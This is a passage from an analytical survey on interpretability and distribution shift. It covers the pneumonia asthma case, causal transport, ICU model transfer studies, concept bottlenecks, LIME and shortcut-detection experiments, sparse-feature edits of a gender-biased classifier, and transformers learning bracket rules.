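The case refutes claim A as a general rule, because three readable models learned the same dangerous pattern. They learned it because it was in the data and made them more accurate. A simple model can still learn a simple shortcut, such as "asthma lowers risk". Readable models might still transfer better on average, and the next section discusses experiments on that question.

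Claim B holds up better. The researchers foresaw a failure that no held-out score would have shown. The GA2M also revealed problems that the rule learner had not. It rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, perhaps for the same reason that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

Another example is the model's graph for heart rate, which hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that no patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range. All such rates were apparently considered normal and entered as zero, as they were for 91 per cent of patients. A hospital that entered a real figure, such as 80, would be using the model in a range where it had no data. Someone reading the graph could warn the hospital about this before it used the model on any patients.

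Still, the asthma story is an anecdote, not an experiment. No hospital used the neural network on patients, so nobody knows how many people it would have harmed. Also, nobody compared the researchers with a group who had to look for problems without a readable model. The researchers were lucky, too, that the rule looked so odd. Caruana remarks that one needs no medical training to question it. A rule that was just as wrong for the new use but sounded plausible would have been much easier to overlook.

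### Editing the asthma term

For claim C, it is convenient that the GA2M's terms add up and that each averages zero over the training patients, because removing one then leaves the average prediction unchanged on the model's scale of risk. Suppose a patient's asthma term is −0.3 and the other terms cancel out, so that the risk without the asthma term is the baseline of 10 per cent. With the term, the predicted risk is 7.6 per cent. If a doctor deletes the term, the risk rises to 10 per cent, and if the doctor redraws it as +0.3, the risk rises to 13 per cent.

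The records don't show which of these edits is best. Choosing between them requires the death rate among people with asthma who go without early, intensive treatment, and the data included few such people. The held-out score is not a reliable guide either. It would probably fall slightly after such an edit, because patients with asthma did die less often in those hospitals. Anyone who makes the change has to trust medical knowledge over the score.

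Editing the model is better than deleting asthma from the data and retraining. Other inputs, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, partly reveal who has asthma, so a retrained model could lower the predicted risk through them instead. Caruana recommends keeping inputs like asthma during training and then editing the finished model, where their effects are visible.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that editing the asthma term leaves the underlying problem in place. The model predicted who dies under the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes the first quantity as risk "under current care". On this view, the problem affects every term in the model. Fast breathing, for example, may look less dangerous than it is because doctors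 respond to it quickly. An editor will correct the asthma term, where the effect was large enough to reverse the sign, but may leave fast breathing alone because its graph still slopes the expected way.

This objection seems right, and Caruana's own account partly supports it. An insurer that wants to forecast the cost of future care should keep the asthma term, because it expects hospitals to keep treating asthma patients intensively. But the same term is dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. So we can't tell from a model alone, however clear it is, whether it is fit for a new use.

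### What claim B requires

The researchers' forecast about asthma can be written as a short argument. The model lowers the risk for people with asthma. It would go on doing so for new patients. In the new use, a low predicted risk would cost those patients the treatment that had kept them alive. More of them would therefore die than the model predicted. Each step depends on something that an interpretation has to provide or that its reader has to know:

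1. The explanation is faithful.
2. It still holds on the inputs that the model will meet in the new setting.
3. Someone knows what will be different there.
4. The result is a prediction definite enough to prove wrong.

The rules accurately described the rule learner, but the researchers also used them as a guide to the neural network, and for that they were incomplete. Caruana believes the network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered risk. The rules contained nothing about either, so correcting the network for asthma alone would have left those errors in place.

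An explanation can also match a model closely on familiar data but poorly elsewhere. The model that tells cows from camels by shape, for example, is right 93 per cent of the time in a collection where 95 per cent of the animals stand on their usual ground. If someone wrongly explained it as a model that goes by the ground, that explanation would predict the model's answer 89 per cent of the time on held-out photographs. Where both animals are equally common on grass and sand, it would predict the answer only half the time. It would also lead a buyer to reject a model that transfers well.

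*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports this problem in small language models trained on tasks such as completing computer code. The experiments replaced each model's internal states with simplified versions like those researchers use to visualise them. The simplified models matched the full models less closely on tests that required systematic generalisation than on familiar data. Sometimes only the full model passed such a test, and sometimes only the simplified one did, so an explanation can make a model look worse or better at transfer than it is.

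Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers should test an explanation under controlled shifts that keep the supposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. They also cite evidence that common measures of faithfulness can mislead on out-of-distribution data. A model simple enough to be its own explanation avoids this difficulty, because the same formula applies to every input. This is probably the best argument for using such models where claim B matters.

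Lipton asks for something like the fourth requirement when discussing the legal right to an explanation. He suggests that such explanations are useful only if they rest on falsifiable propositions and give people a way to contest them. "The model attends to the lungs" is too vague to be falsified. DeGrave and colleagues tested a claim that could easily have turned out false: swapping the left–right markers would change the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping other patches of the same size.

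A hospital that can label some of its own X-rays can test a model on them, and may not need to interpret it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) contrasts the demand for explanations with reliabilism, roughly the view that evidence of reliable performance can justify relying on a model that nobody understands. In the asthma case, though, the only way to get that evidence would have been to let the model send patients with asthma home and record how many died. Interpretation is most useful where labels would come too late or cost too much, or where a test would be unethical.

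### The transport formula

Knowing what will be different in a new setting is the hardest of the four requirements to meet by studying the model, since most of the relevant facts lie outside it. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out which facts one needs to tell whether the result of a medical or social experiment in one population holds in another.

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that 80 per cent of young patients and 40 per cent of old patients recover with a certain treatment. Three quarters of the patients there are young, so the overall recovery rate is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent. In New York only one quarter are young. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the rate there will be 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 per cent. In general,

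$$P^*\big(y\mid do(x)\big)=\sum_z P\big(y\mid do(x),z\big)\,P^*(z)$$

An asterisk marks quantities in the new population. The outcome *y* is recovery, and *z* is the age group. *do*(*x*) means the experimenters give everyone the treatment *x*, instead of observing people who chose it. So the formula takes the result for each age group from the trial and the size of each group from the new city.

This is the same arithmetic that gave the second hospital's error rate from its share of portable X-rays, and demographers have used it for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add an analysis of when it is valid. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers grouped patients by language skills instead. Suppose also that half the patients in Los Angeles are young, so 60 per cent recover overall. If all the old patients there have good language skills and all the young ones have poor skills, the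 trial will show 40 per cent recovery among people with good skills and 80 per cent among people with poor ones. A survey in New York finds that 75 per cent of patients have good skills, so the formula gives 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 per cent.

That answer is correct if New York has more old people. But perhaps New York has the same mix of ages and its young people acquire language skills earlier. Then 60 per cent will recover there, just as in Los Angeles, because skills have no effect on recovery. The survey result is the same in both cases, so researchers can only choose between 50 and 60 per cent if they know why the two cities differ.

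The formula can also fail if the treatment changes *z*. When *z* is blood pressure and the drug lowers it, the size of each group in the new city depends on who takes the drug, so the correct weights are different.

To keep track of such differences, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and add a square pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a square is a substantial claim that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a square, nothing carries over from the trial. If only a few do, their rules show whether a formula exists and what data it needs. But deciding where the squares belong takes knowledge of both populations, which Pearl and Bareinboim admit is a demanding requirement.

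In the asthma case, the square belongs at treatment. Suppose that 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die under the usual care, and 11 per cent of the others. If 30 per cent of a second hospital's patients have asthma and it treats them as the first hospital did, its death rate will be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 11 = 9.2 per cent. The model's figures still apply, and only the mix of patients has changed. But if the hospital uses the model to send people with asthma home, and 20 per cent of them die, the rate rises to 13.7 per cent. Reweighting the old records could not have produced that figure, because the 5 per cent applies only to patients with asthma who receive the usual care.

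An interpretation that shows a model uses asthma lets the reader work out which squares to worry about. A square is harmless if its variable has no bearing on the outcome or on anything the model uses. For the X-ray models, one square to worry about would be at the metal markers.

### Robust agents and causal models

If transfer requires knowledge of causes, a system that transfers well should contain such knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their paper, an agent is anything that makes a decision from what it observes and gets a score for the result. A causal model of its environment lists which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible average score and its own.

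They prove that if an agent makes the best decision under every shift in a certain large set, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its score. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out the best decision after each shift.

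An example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. An agent has to say whether a patient has pneumonia, knows nothing about the patient, and scores a point for a correct answer. On the ordinary ward 20 per cent of patients have it, so the best answer is "no". The agent then learns of a shift that gives pneumonia to a randomly chosen share *q* of patients. The share who are ill becomes *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which reaches one half when *q* is 0.375. An ideal agent changes its answer at that point. An observer who sees only the value of *q* at which the answer changes can calculate the original 20 per cent from it.

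Shifts in other variables show what causes what. If making every patient smoke moves the point at which the agent changes its answer, but making every patient cough doesn't, then smoking affects pneumonia and coughing does not. The proof applies this method to whole networks of causes, including ones that the agent can't observe.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent has to do well under shifts in every variable of the environment, and under random mixtures of those shifts. No real model has passed such a test.
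- The shifts are interventions, which change a variable directly. Changes in who gets into the data fall outside the theorem, and hospitals often differ in just that way.
- The best decision has to depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about it.
- The decision can't affect the score by changing the environment. Predicting a patient's risk meets this condition. Admitting the patient doesn't, because it changes whether the patient survives. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to such decisions.

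Richens and Everitt point out that the agent's task is easier if it knows in advance which shift has happened. Without that information, the agent still needs all the knowledge the easier task requires, so assuming it knows the shift is not a further restriction.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge risks well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI system would need the same causal information. A readable model trained on the old ward's records contains this information only if the records, or assumptions that somebody built in, supply it. Richens and Everitt note that, in general, even unlimited pairs of symptoms and diagnoses aren't enough to determine which causes which. In the pneumonia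 project, the doctors at the meeting supplied the causal knowledge.

The theorem is therefore good evidence that robust transfer and causal knowledge go together, at least for very robust agents, but not that anyone could read the knowledge inside the agent. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's decisions are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one can be calculated from the other. In the same sense, a pocket calculator that never makes a mistake contains the multiplication table, even though someone who opened it would not find a table inside.

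Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from a capable agent, and they tried this in simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each. The extracted model describes the environment, not how the agent reaches a decision. It would help a scientist who wanted to learn about pneumonia from a successful system.

The extraction would help a hospital much less in deciding whether to trust a system. It uses the system's decisions under a great many known shifts, and is reliable only if those decisions are close to the best possible. A hospital that had established this would already know that the system transfers. Without that evidence, the hospital has to judge from a few outside tests or from what researchers can find in the system's internals.

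## Whether interpretable models transfer better, and whether explanations expose those that will not

Intensive care is a good place to test claim A, that interpretable models transfer better than opaque ones. Doctors there have long used risk scores simple enough to add up by hand, and public collections of patient records let researchers build a model on one hospital's data and test it on another's. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers 572 studies of machine learning in intensive care, of which only 84 tested a model on outside data, where AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. Two American collections, MIMIC and eICU, account for five in six of those 84, so the evidence comes from a narrow range of hospitals.

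### Simple and complex models at a second hospital

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) moved six kinds of model between a hospital in Dresden and one in Boston, in both directions. Two were simple (logistic regression and a decision tree), two were additive models related to the GA2M that revealed the asthma pattern, and two were complex (boosted trees and a neural network). Each model used 28 routine measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care, stay at least seven days, or return within 72 hours of leaving.

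The team measured the cost of moving a model *f* in two ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{spec}}(f)=\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(f)-\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}}(f)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{comp}}(f)=\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(f)-\max_{g}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(g)$$

The first is the change in the model's own performance, and the second is how far it is behind the best of the six models at the new hospital. If boosted trees fall from 0.90 to 0.84 and logistic regression falls from 0.82 to 0.81, the regression has lost less. The new hospital should still choose the trees, which are 0.03 ahead.

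Bohlen and colleagues found that the simple and additive models transferred significantly better than the complex ones. Hospitals with enough data of their own generally did better still by training a model locally. The statistical tests use 25 evaluations of each model in each direction, but all of them come from the same two hospitals, so they provide little evidence of how the result would vary across others. The team also left out treatments and reasons for admission because these differ most between hospitals. This is sensible practice, but it made the shift in the data milder than it might be in use.

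Results from smaller studies differ on which kind of model does best on outside patients. In *A machine learning model for prediction of cardiac arrest-associated acute kidney injury*, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.825 on outside patients and a neural network had 0.679. In *Construction and validation of a 28-day mortality prediction model for refeeding syndrome*, logistic regression scored 0.809 on one outside group and a random forest only 0.583, but the models were about level on a second group. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.801 to 0.754 in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. The gap was widest in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, where deep networks reached about 0.96 at an outside hospital and logistic regression 0.63. Those networks could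 follow a patient's measurements over time, which may have helped them more than their complexity did.

Comparisons with established clinical scores have a similar problem. *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models* points out that its models used 31 variables while the clinical scores used fewer, so any difference in accuracy may come from the extra information.

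Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built scores short enough to print on a card. They trained them on 30,238 patients from MIMIC and tested them on eICU, which comes from other hospitals. On eICU, a score with 15 variables reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.844 for SAPS II, an established score with 17 variables, and 0.873 for APACHE IVa, which uses 142. A short score can therefore transfer very well. But the scores it was compared with on eICU were also readable formulas, and the team tested random forests and boosted trees only on MIMIC, so the result doesn't show that opaque models transfer worse.

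The 15-variable score also had a higher AUROC on the outside patients than the 0.836 it had on its own held-out patients, presumably because the eICU patients were easier to rank. A change in AUROC reflects the patients as well as the model, so only a comparison of several models on the same outside patients can test claim A.

Outside medicine, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, compared random forests and neural networks with straight-line formulas that each used a single well-chosen input. Within the range of the training data, the formulas' average error was twice that of the complex models. Beyond that range it was only 5 per cent larger, and the formulas did better on about 40 per cent of the tasks.

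These results support a weak form of claim A. Simple models often lose less performance in a new setting, but a complex model that performs much better at first can remain better after the move. This fits Ben-David and colleagues' bound, in which a smaller class of models lowers one term and may raise another.

### Training a network to look at the object

Other researchers have tried to make a complex network more interpretable during training and then checked whether it transfers better. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on about 25,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as horses and skateboards, which people had outlined. On every fifth pass through the data, the program checked whether the hottest point of the network's heatmap fell inside the outline. If it fell outside, the program blanked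 out the network's activity outside the outline before adjusting the parameters, so that the network had to learn from the object and not its surroundings.

The team then tested the network on six kinds of picture it had not been trained on: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all six. The average relative gain was 2.56 per cent, which is a little over one percentage point because the network's accuracy averaged about 51 per cent. On held-out photographs the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 62.04 and 61.87 per cent.

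Careful tuning of ordinary training can erase gains of this size, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed with its DomainBed test. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gains, though, because Zunino and colleagues trained each version three times and saw the same trend with a second collection of photographs.

It is less clear what interpretability has to do with the gain, because only the guided network learned from the outlines, which contain a lot of extra human information. A fairer comparison would give another network the same outlines in a different form, for example by pasting the outlined objects onto random backgrounds.

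Zunino and colleagues also count a heatmap as a better explanation when it highlights the object. Crowd workers shared that preference, choosing the guided network's heatmap for about 80 per cent of the images on which they reached a majority. But if a classifier recognises cows by the grass, a heatmap that highlights the grass explains its decision accurately. The team's definition treats a network as more explainable when it uses the right evidence, so it already assumes some link between explainability and transfer.

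Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, used heatmaps during training to make a network draw on a more diverse set of features. The method did well on some of the image collections in DomainBed, and its benefit doesn't depend on anyone looking at the heatmaps.

### Reaching a diagnosis through medical concepts

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tests KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model that has to reach its diagnosis through concepts doctors use. KnoBo first estimates the answers to 150 yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is there lung collapse?" It then uses a weighted sum of those answers to make the diagnosis. A reader can inspect every answer and weight.

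The team built medical knowledge into KnoBo at three points. GPT-4 wrote the questions from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. To teach the system what each concept looks like in an X-ray, a second language model read the written reports that accompany 377,110 X-rays and marked which concepts were present. Finally, a language model decided whether each concept should count for or against a diagnosis, and training penalised weights that disagreed. For one diagnosis and *K* concepts, the quantity to minimise is

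$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\big|\tanh(w_c)-s_c\big|$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $w_c$ is the weight on concept *c*, and $s_c$ is +1 if the concept should count for the diagnosis and −1 if it should count against it. The function tanh maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1, so a weight with the wrong sign always gives a higher loss than one with the right sign.

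Yang and colleagues then built ten sets of images with a deliberate shortcut, five of X-rays and five of skin lesions. In one set, all the positive training images came from patients of one sex and all the negative ones from patients of the other. In the test images, the link was reversed. A model that followed only the shortcut would score 0 per cent on the test images, and guessing would score 50.

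| Model | X-rays, same shortcut | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same shortcut | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image network, fully retrained | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Large image network, only a new last layer | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| Network trained on the concept data, with no named concepts in its answer | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| Named concepts plus an unreadable correction | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
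| Named concepts selected using the training images | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.9% | 51.4% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

The third model in the table helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of readability. It learned from the same concept data as KnoBo, but nobody can read its answer as a sum of named concepts. On reversed X-rays it beat the network with only a new last layer by 24 points, and KnoBo beat that network by 28, so most of KnoBo's gain there did not require readability. On skin images the concept data alone accounted for 7 points of KnoBo's 18-point gain, so the bottleneck mattered more.

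Readable concepts on their own helped little. The fourth model used KnoBo's concepts but could correct its answer with other features of the image, and the shortcut evidently returned through that correction. The fifth used only named concepts, but they came partly from the misleading training images. It also used a different method to recognise concepts, so the choice of concepts may not explain its whole deficit.

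The names play no part in KnoBo's calculation, so the model would transfer just as well if someone deleted the text of the 150 questions after training. They are useful because they let the team build medical knowledge into the model. Nobody can say whether an unnamed feature inside an image network should count for or against pneumonia. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues required their risk scores to move in only one direction as measurements such as bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, increased, accuracy on outside patients improved.

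KnoBo is still far from robust. It scored 58.8 per cent on reversed X-rays, not much better than guessing. Where the shortcut was the patient's age, it scored 38.8 per cent, so it must still have been using age, perhaps because some of the 150 findings are more common in older people. Real shortcuts are also seldom this complete and seldom reverse. On collections without a deliberate shortcut, KnoBo was 0.7 points less accurate than the network with a new last layer on X-rays, and 6.2 points less accurate than the fully retrained network on skin images.

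### Choosing a classifier by its explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) provides the best-known support for claim B, that an interpretation lets people foresee failures. Its method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to those changes and presents the words with the largest weights as the explanation.

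In one experiment, two classifiers labelled posts from internet discussion groups as Christian or atheist. The first had learned to use header lines and authors' names, which identify the group but have nothing to do with religion. Researchers had removed many such words by hand from the second classifier's training data. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 against 88.6 per cent), but the second was more accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (69.0 against 57.3 per cent).

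Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers the explanations for a few posts and asked which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Most chose the second classifier, although the first had the higher held-out score. The task suited the method, since the classifiers differed in exactly the kind of word that such explanations display. No group chose without seeing explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

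In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong: a husky in snow that it called a wolf, and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then showed the students the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts the classifier had used.

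| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students had all taken a course in machine learning, and nearly half had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Being asked the same questions twice may also have made them suspicious. The experiment included no good classifier, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have counted as a success.

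### When nobody suspects the shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added the missing comparisons. Its 200 participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some relying on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned half the groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a chosen concept affects the prediction, or the training images that had most influenced it. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

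| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept scores led participants to reject the shortcut classifier, and only when participants had been warned. Because the user has to name a concept first, such as a striped pattern, these scores can help confirm a suspected shortcut but can't reveal one the user hasn't thought of.

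Even without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the shortcut classifier from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the influential training images lowered the rating of the sound classifier just as much.

Adebayo and colleagues also measured how reliable heatmaps are when the shortcut is visible. They trained some models to rely on a small text tag in the image and confirmed that others did not use it. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For one common kind of heatmap on hand X-rays, the score was 0.65 for models that used the tag and 0.56 for models that did not. On dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76. So the heatmap marked the tag about as clearly whether or not the model used it.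 When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the heatmaps revealed it reliably.

These findings are compatible with those of Ribeiro and colleagues. The students saw photographs with visible snow, and two mistakes that pointed to it. The crowd workers saw authors' names, which look absurd as evidence of someone's religion. In both cases people already knew enough to recognise the shortcut once an explanation drew attention to it, much as the pneumonia researchers could see that the asthma rule was odd. A blurred background is not recognisable as a shortcut in this way, and an inspector will never see the hospital's tag marked if none of the sample images contain it. Participants in the two experiments also had different tasks, and picking the better of two classifiers side by side is easier than deciding whether a single one is good enough to use.

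*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues with a way to score different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may reveal it after all. But a calculation can detect a difference between two sets of explanations that a person would overlook, so a good score would not by itself overturn the results with human participants. More recently, Chapagai and colleagues (2026) found in work on X-rays that heatmaps added almost nothing to an error detector.

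Readable models may make failures to transfer easier to foresee. Bohlen and colleagues used the curves of their additive models, among other tools, to find measurements whose relation to the outcome differed between Dresden and Boston because the hospitals collected their data differently. But they had records from both hospitals and were explaining why some models had already failed. A buyer would have to predict such failures in advance, and apart from anecdotes like the asthma case, there is little evidence of how often people can do this.

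### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of claim C, that an interpretation lets people repair a model. Crowd workers saw explanations from the worse of the two religion classifiers and marked words that it should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed its new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, each classifier had lost about 200 words and did much better on the websites. The workers did not know those websites existed.

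This works for a classifier whose inputs are words, but deleting a word like "she" from a large language model would not remove what it has learned about gender. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for something similar to delete inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as language associated with women, whereas single neurons in the same model were almost impossible to interpret.

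The team trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses using their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so, as in the COVID-19 collections, the training data alone can't show whether the labels refer to gender or profession.

Marks and colleagues then identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. As an optional last step they trained the edited classifier further on the same biographies as before. They tested every version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

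| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
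| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should match it half the time. Judging by its two scores, the original classified correctly about 99 per cent of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24 per cent of female professors and male nurses. After the edit and further training, those figures were about 95 and 91 per cent.

The repaired classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, but slightly less accurate for the worst group. A developer who can collect biographies of male nurses and female professors therefore doesn't need the method. It is valuable when such data don't exist, because a person can instead judge which features to remove. Choosing these features by reading them worked as well overall as choosing them with the help of balanced labels.

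However, the judges were the researchers themselves, and they knew that gender was the shortcut. The method doesn't require that knowledge, but it amounts to the warning in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. Gender is also easy to recognise in text, whereas people might not recognise what a feature represents if it responds to the make of an X-ray machine.

Later work has confirmed the basic result without filling this gap. *SAEBench* (2025) automated the procedure and extended it to Amazon reviews to compare sparse autoencoders. It replaced human judgement with a program that learned from gender labels which features to remove, so it tests whether the features are separate enough to delete, but not whether people can find the right ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test with a faster way to identify the relevant features.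 The repaired classifiers matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the earlier method using fewer features, and their accuracy on gender was again close to 50 per cent.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that such repairs will last when the data change. They cite an experiment in which a feature found in chat-formatted text and linked to a model's refusals did not carry over to ordinary web text. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent gender in data where gender and profession coincide may do something else where they don't. In the biography test, the repair held on data that broke that link, which is evidence against their worry in this one case. Showing this required labelled biographies from all four groups.

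## Predicting behaviour on unseen data from a model's internals

Claim B is that an interpretation lets people foresee where a model will fail. The most direct test is to look inside a model while it handles familiar data, predict how it will behave on unfamiliar data, and then check. Two research teams did this in 2025, and both predicted behaviour clearly better than guessing. They disagree about whether a prediction has to be based on parts of the model that produce the behaviour.

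### Two rules for judging brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules could produce the right labels. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, as in correctly written arithmetic.

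| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training and held-out data |
| `((()` | False | False | Training and held-out data |
| `)(` | True | False | New strings only |

The training data are deliberately underspecified, because both rules fit every training string. A model that follows the nesting rule calls all 1,000 new strings false, and a model that only counts calls them all true. A programmer who wanted a tool for checking code would need the nesting rule.

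The team trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks had one, two or three layers and also differed in training settings and random seed. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings. On the new strings, 66 networks classified everything as true, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28 classified at least 90 per cent as false. Among networks with identical settings, a different random start or order of training examples could change the share classified as false by more than 90 percentage points.

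Eighteen single-layer networks instead called a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets about half of the false ones wrong. Their held-out answers would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

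### Attention heads that track nesting

A transformer collects information through components called attention heads. At each position in a string, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and takes more information from those with higher weights. The weights add up to 1. These networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights at that marker.

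The string `())(((` is false under both rules. After the third bracket there are two closing brackets and only one opening one, so the third position, and only the third, violates the nesting rule. A head singles out this violation if it gives the third bracket a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, or if it gives the third bracket 0 and the others 0.2 each. A network that only counts brackets has no obvious use for such a pattern, because order doesn't affect the count.

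Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights separated violating positions from the rest in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both. They predicted that any network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head called most of the new strings false, as predicted. But only 68 per cent of the networks that did so had a hierarchical head. The rest apparently applied the rule in some other way. Earlier theoretical work had shown that even a network that spreads its attention evenly can apply it.

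Someone who knew only how each network had been trained could also make a forecast. The team compared the methods by AUROC, which here measures how well a method ranks nesting networks above the others:

| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
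| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen how networks with the same settings behaved, the settings alone gave the best forecast. When they held out every network with a particular depth and weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training), forecasts from the settings were little better than guessing. The heads were still informative, though less so than among networks with familiar settings. A buyer is usually in the second situation, because suppliers train their models in ways the buyer has never tested.

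The general statistics, such as how much weight falls on the last tenth of the string, predicted slightly better than the readable pattern, and nobody has to understand them. But a program had to learn how to use them from 150 networks whose behaviour on new strings was already known. The forecast from hierarchical heads follows from what the nesting rule requires, so it could be applied to a single network with no others to compare it with.

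### What happened when the team disabled the heads

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify which parts of a network produce a behaviour, usually by disabling a part and checking whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which erased all the attention patterns. If the hierarchical heads were carrying out the nesting rule, the networks should then have followed it less.

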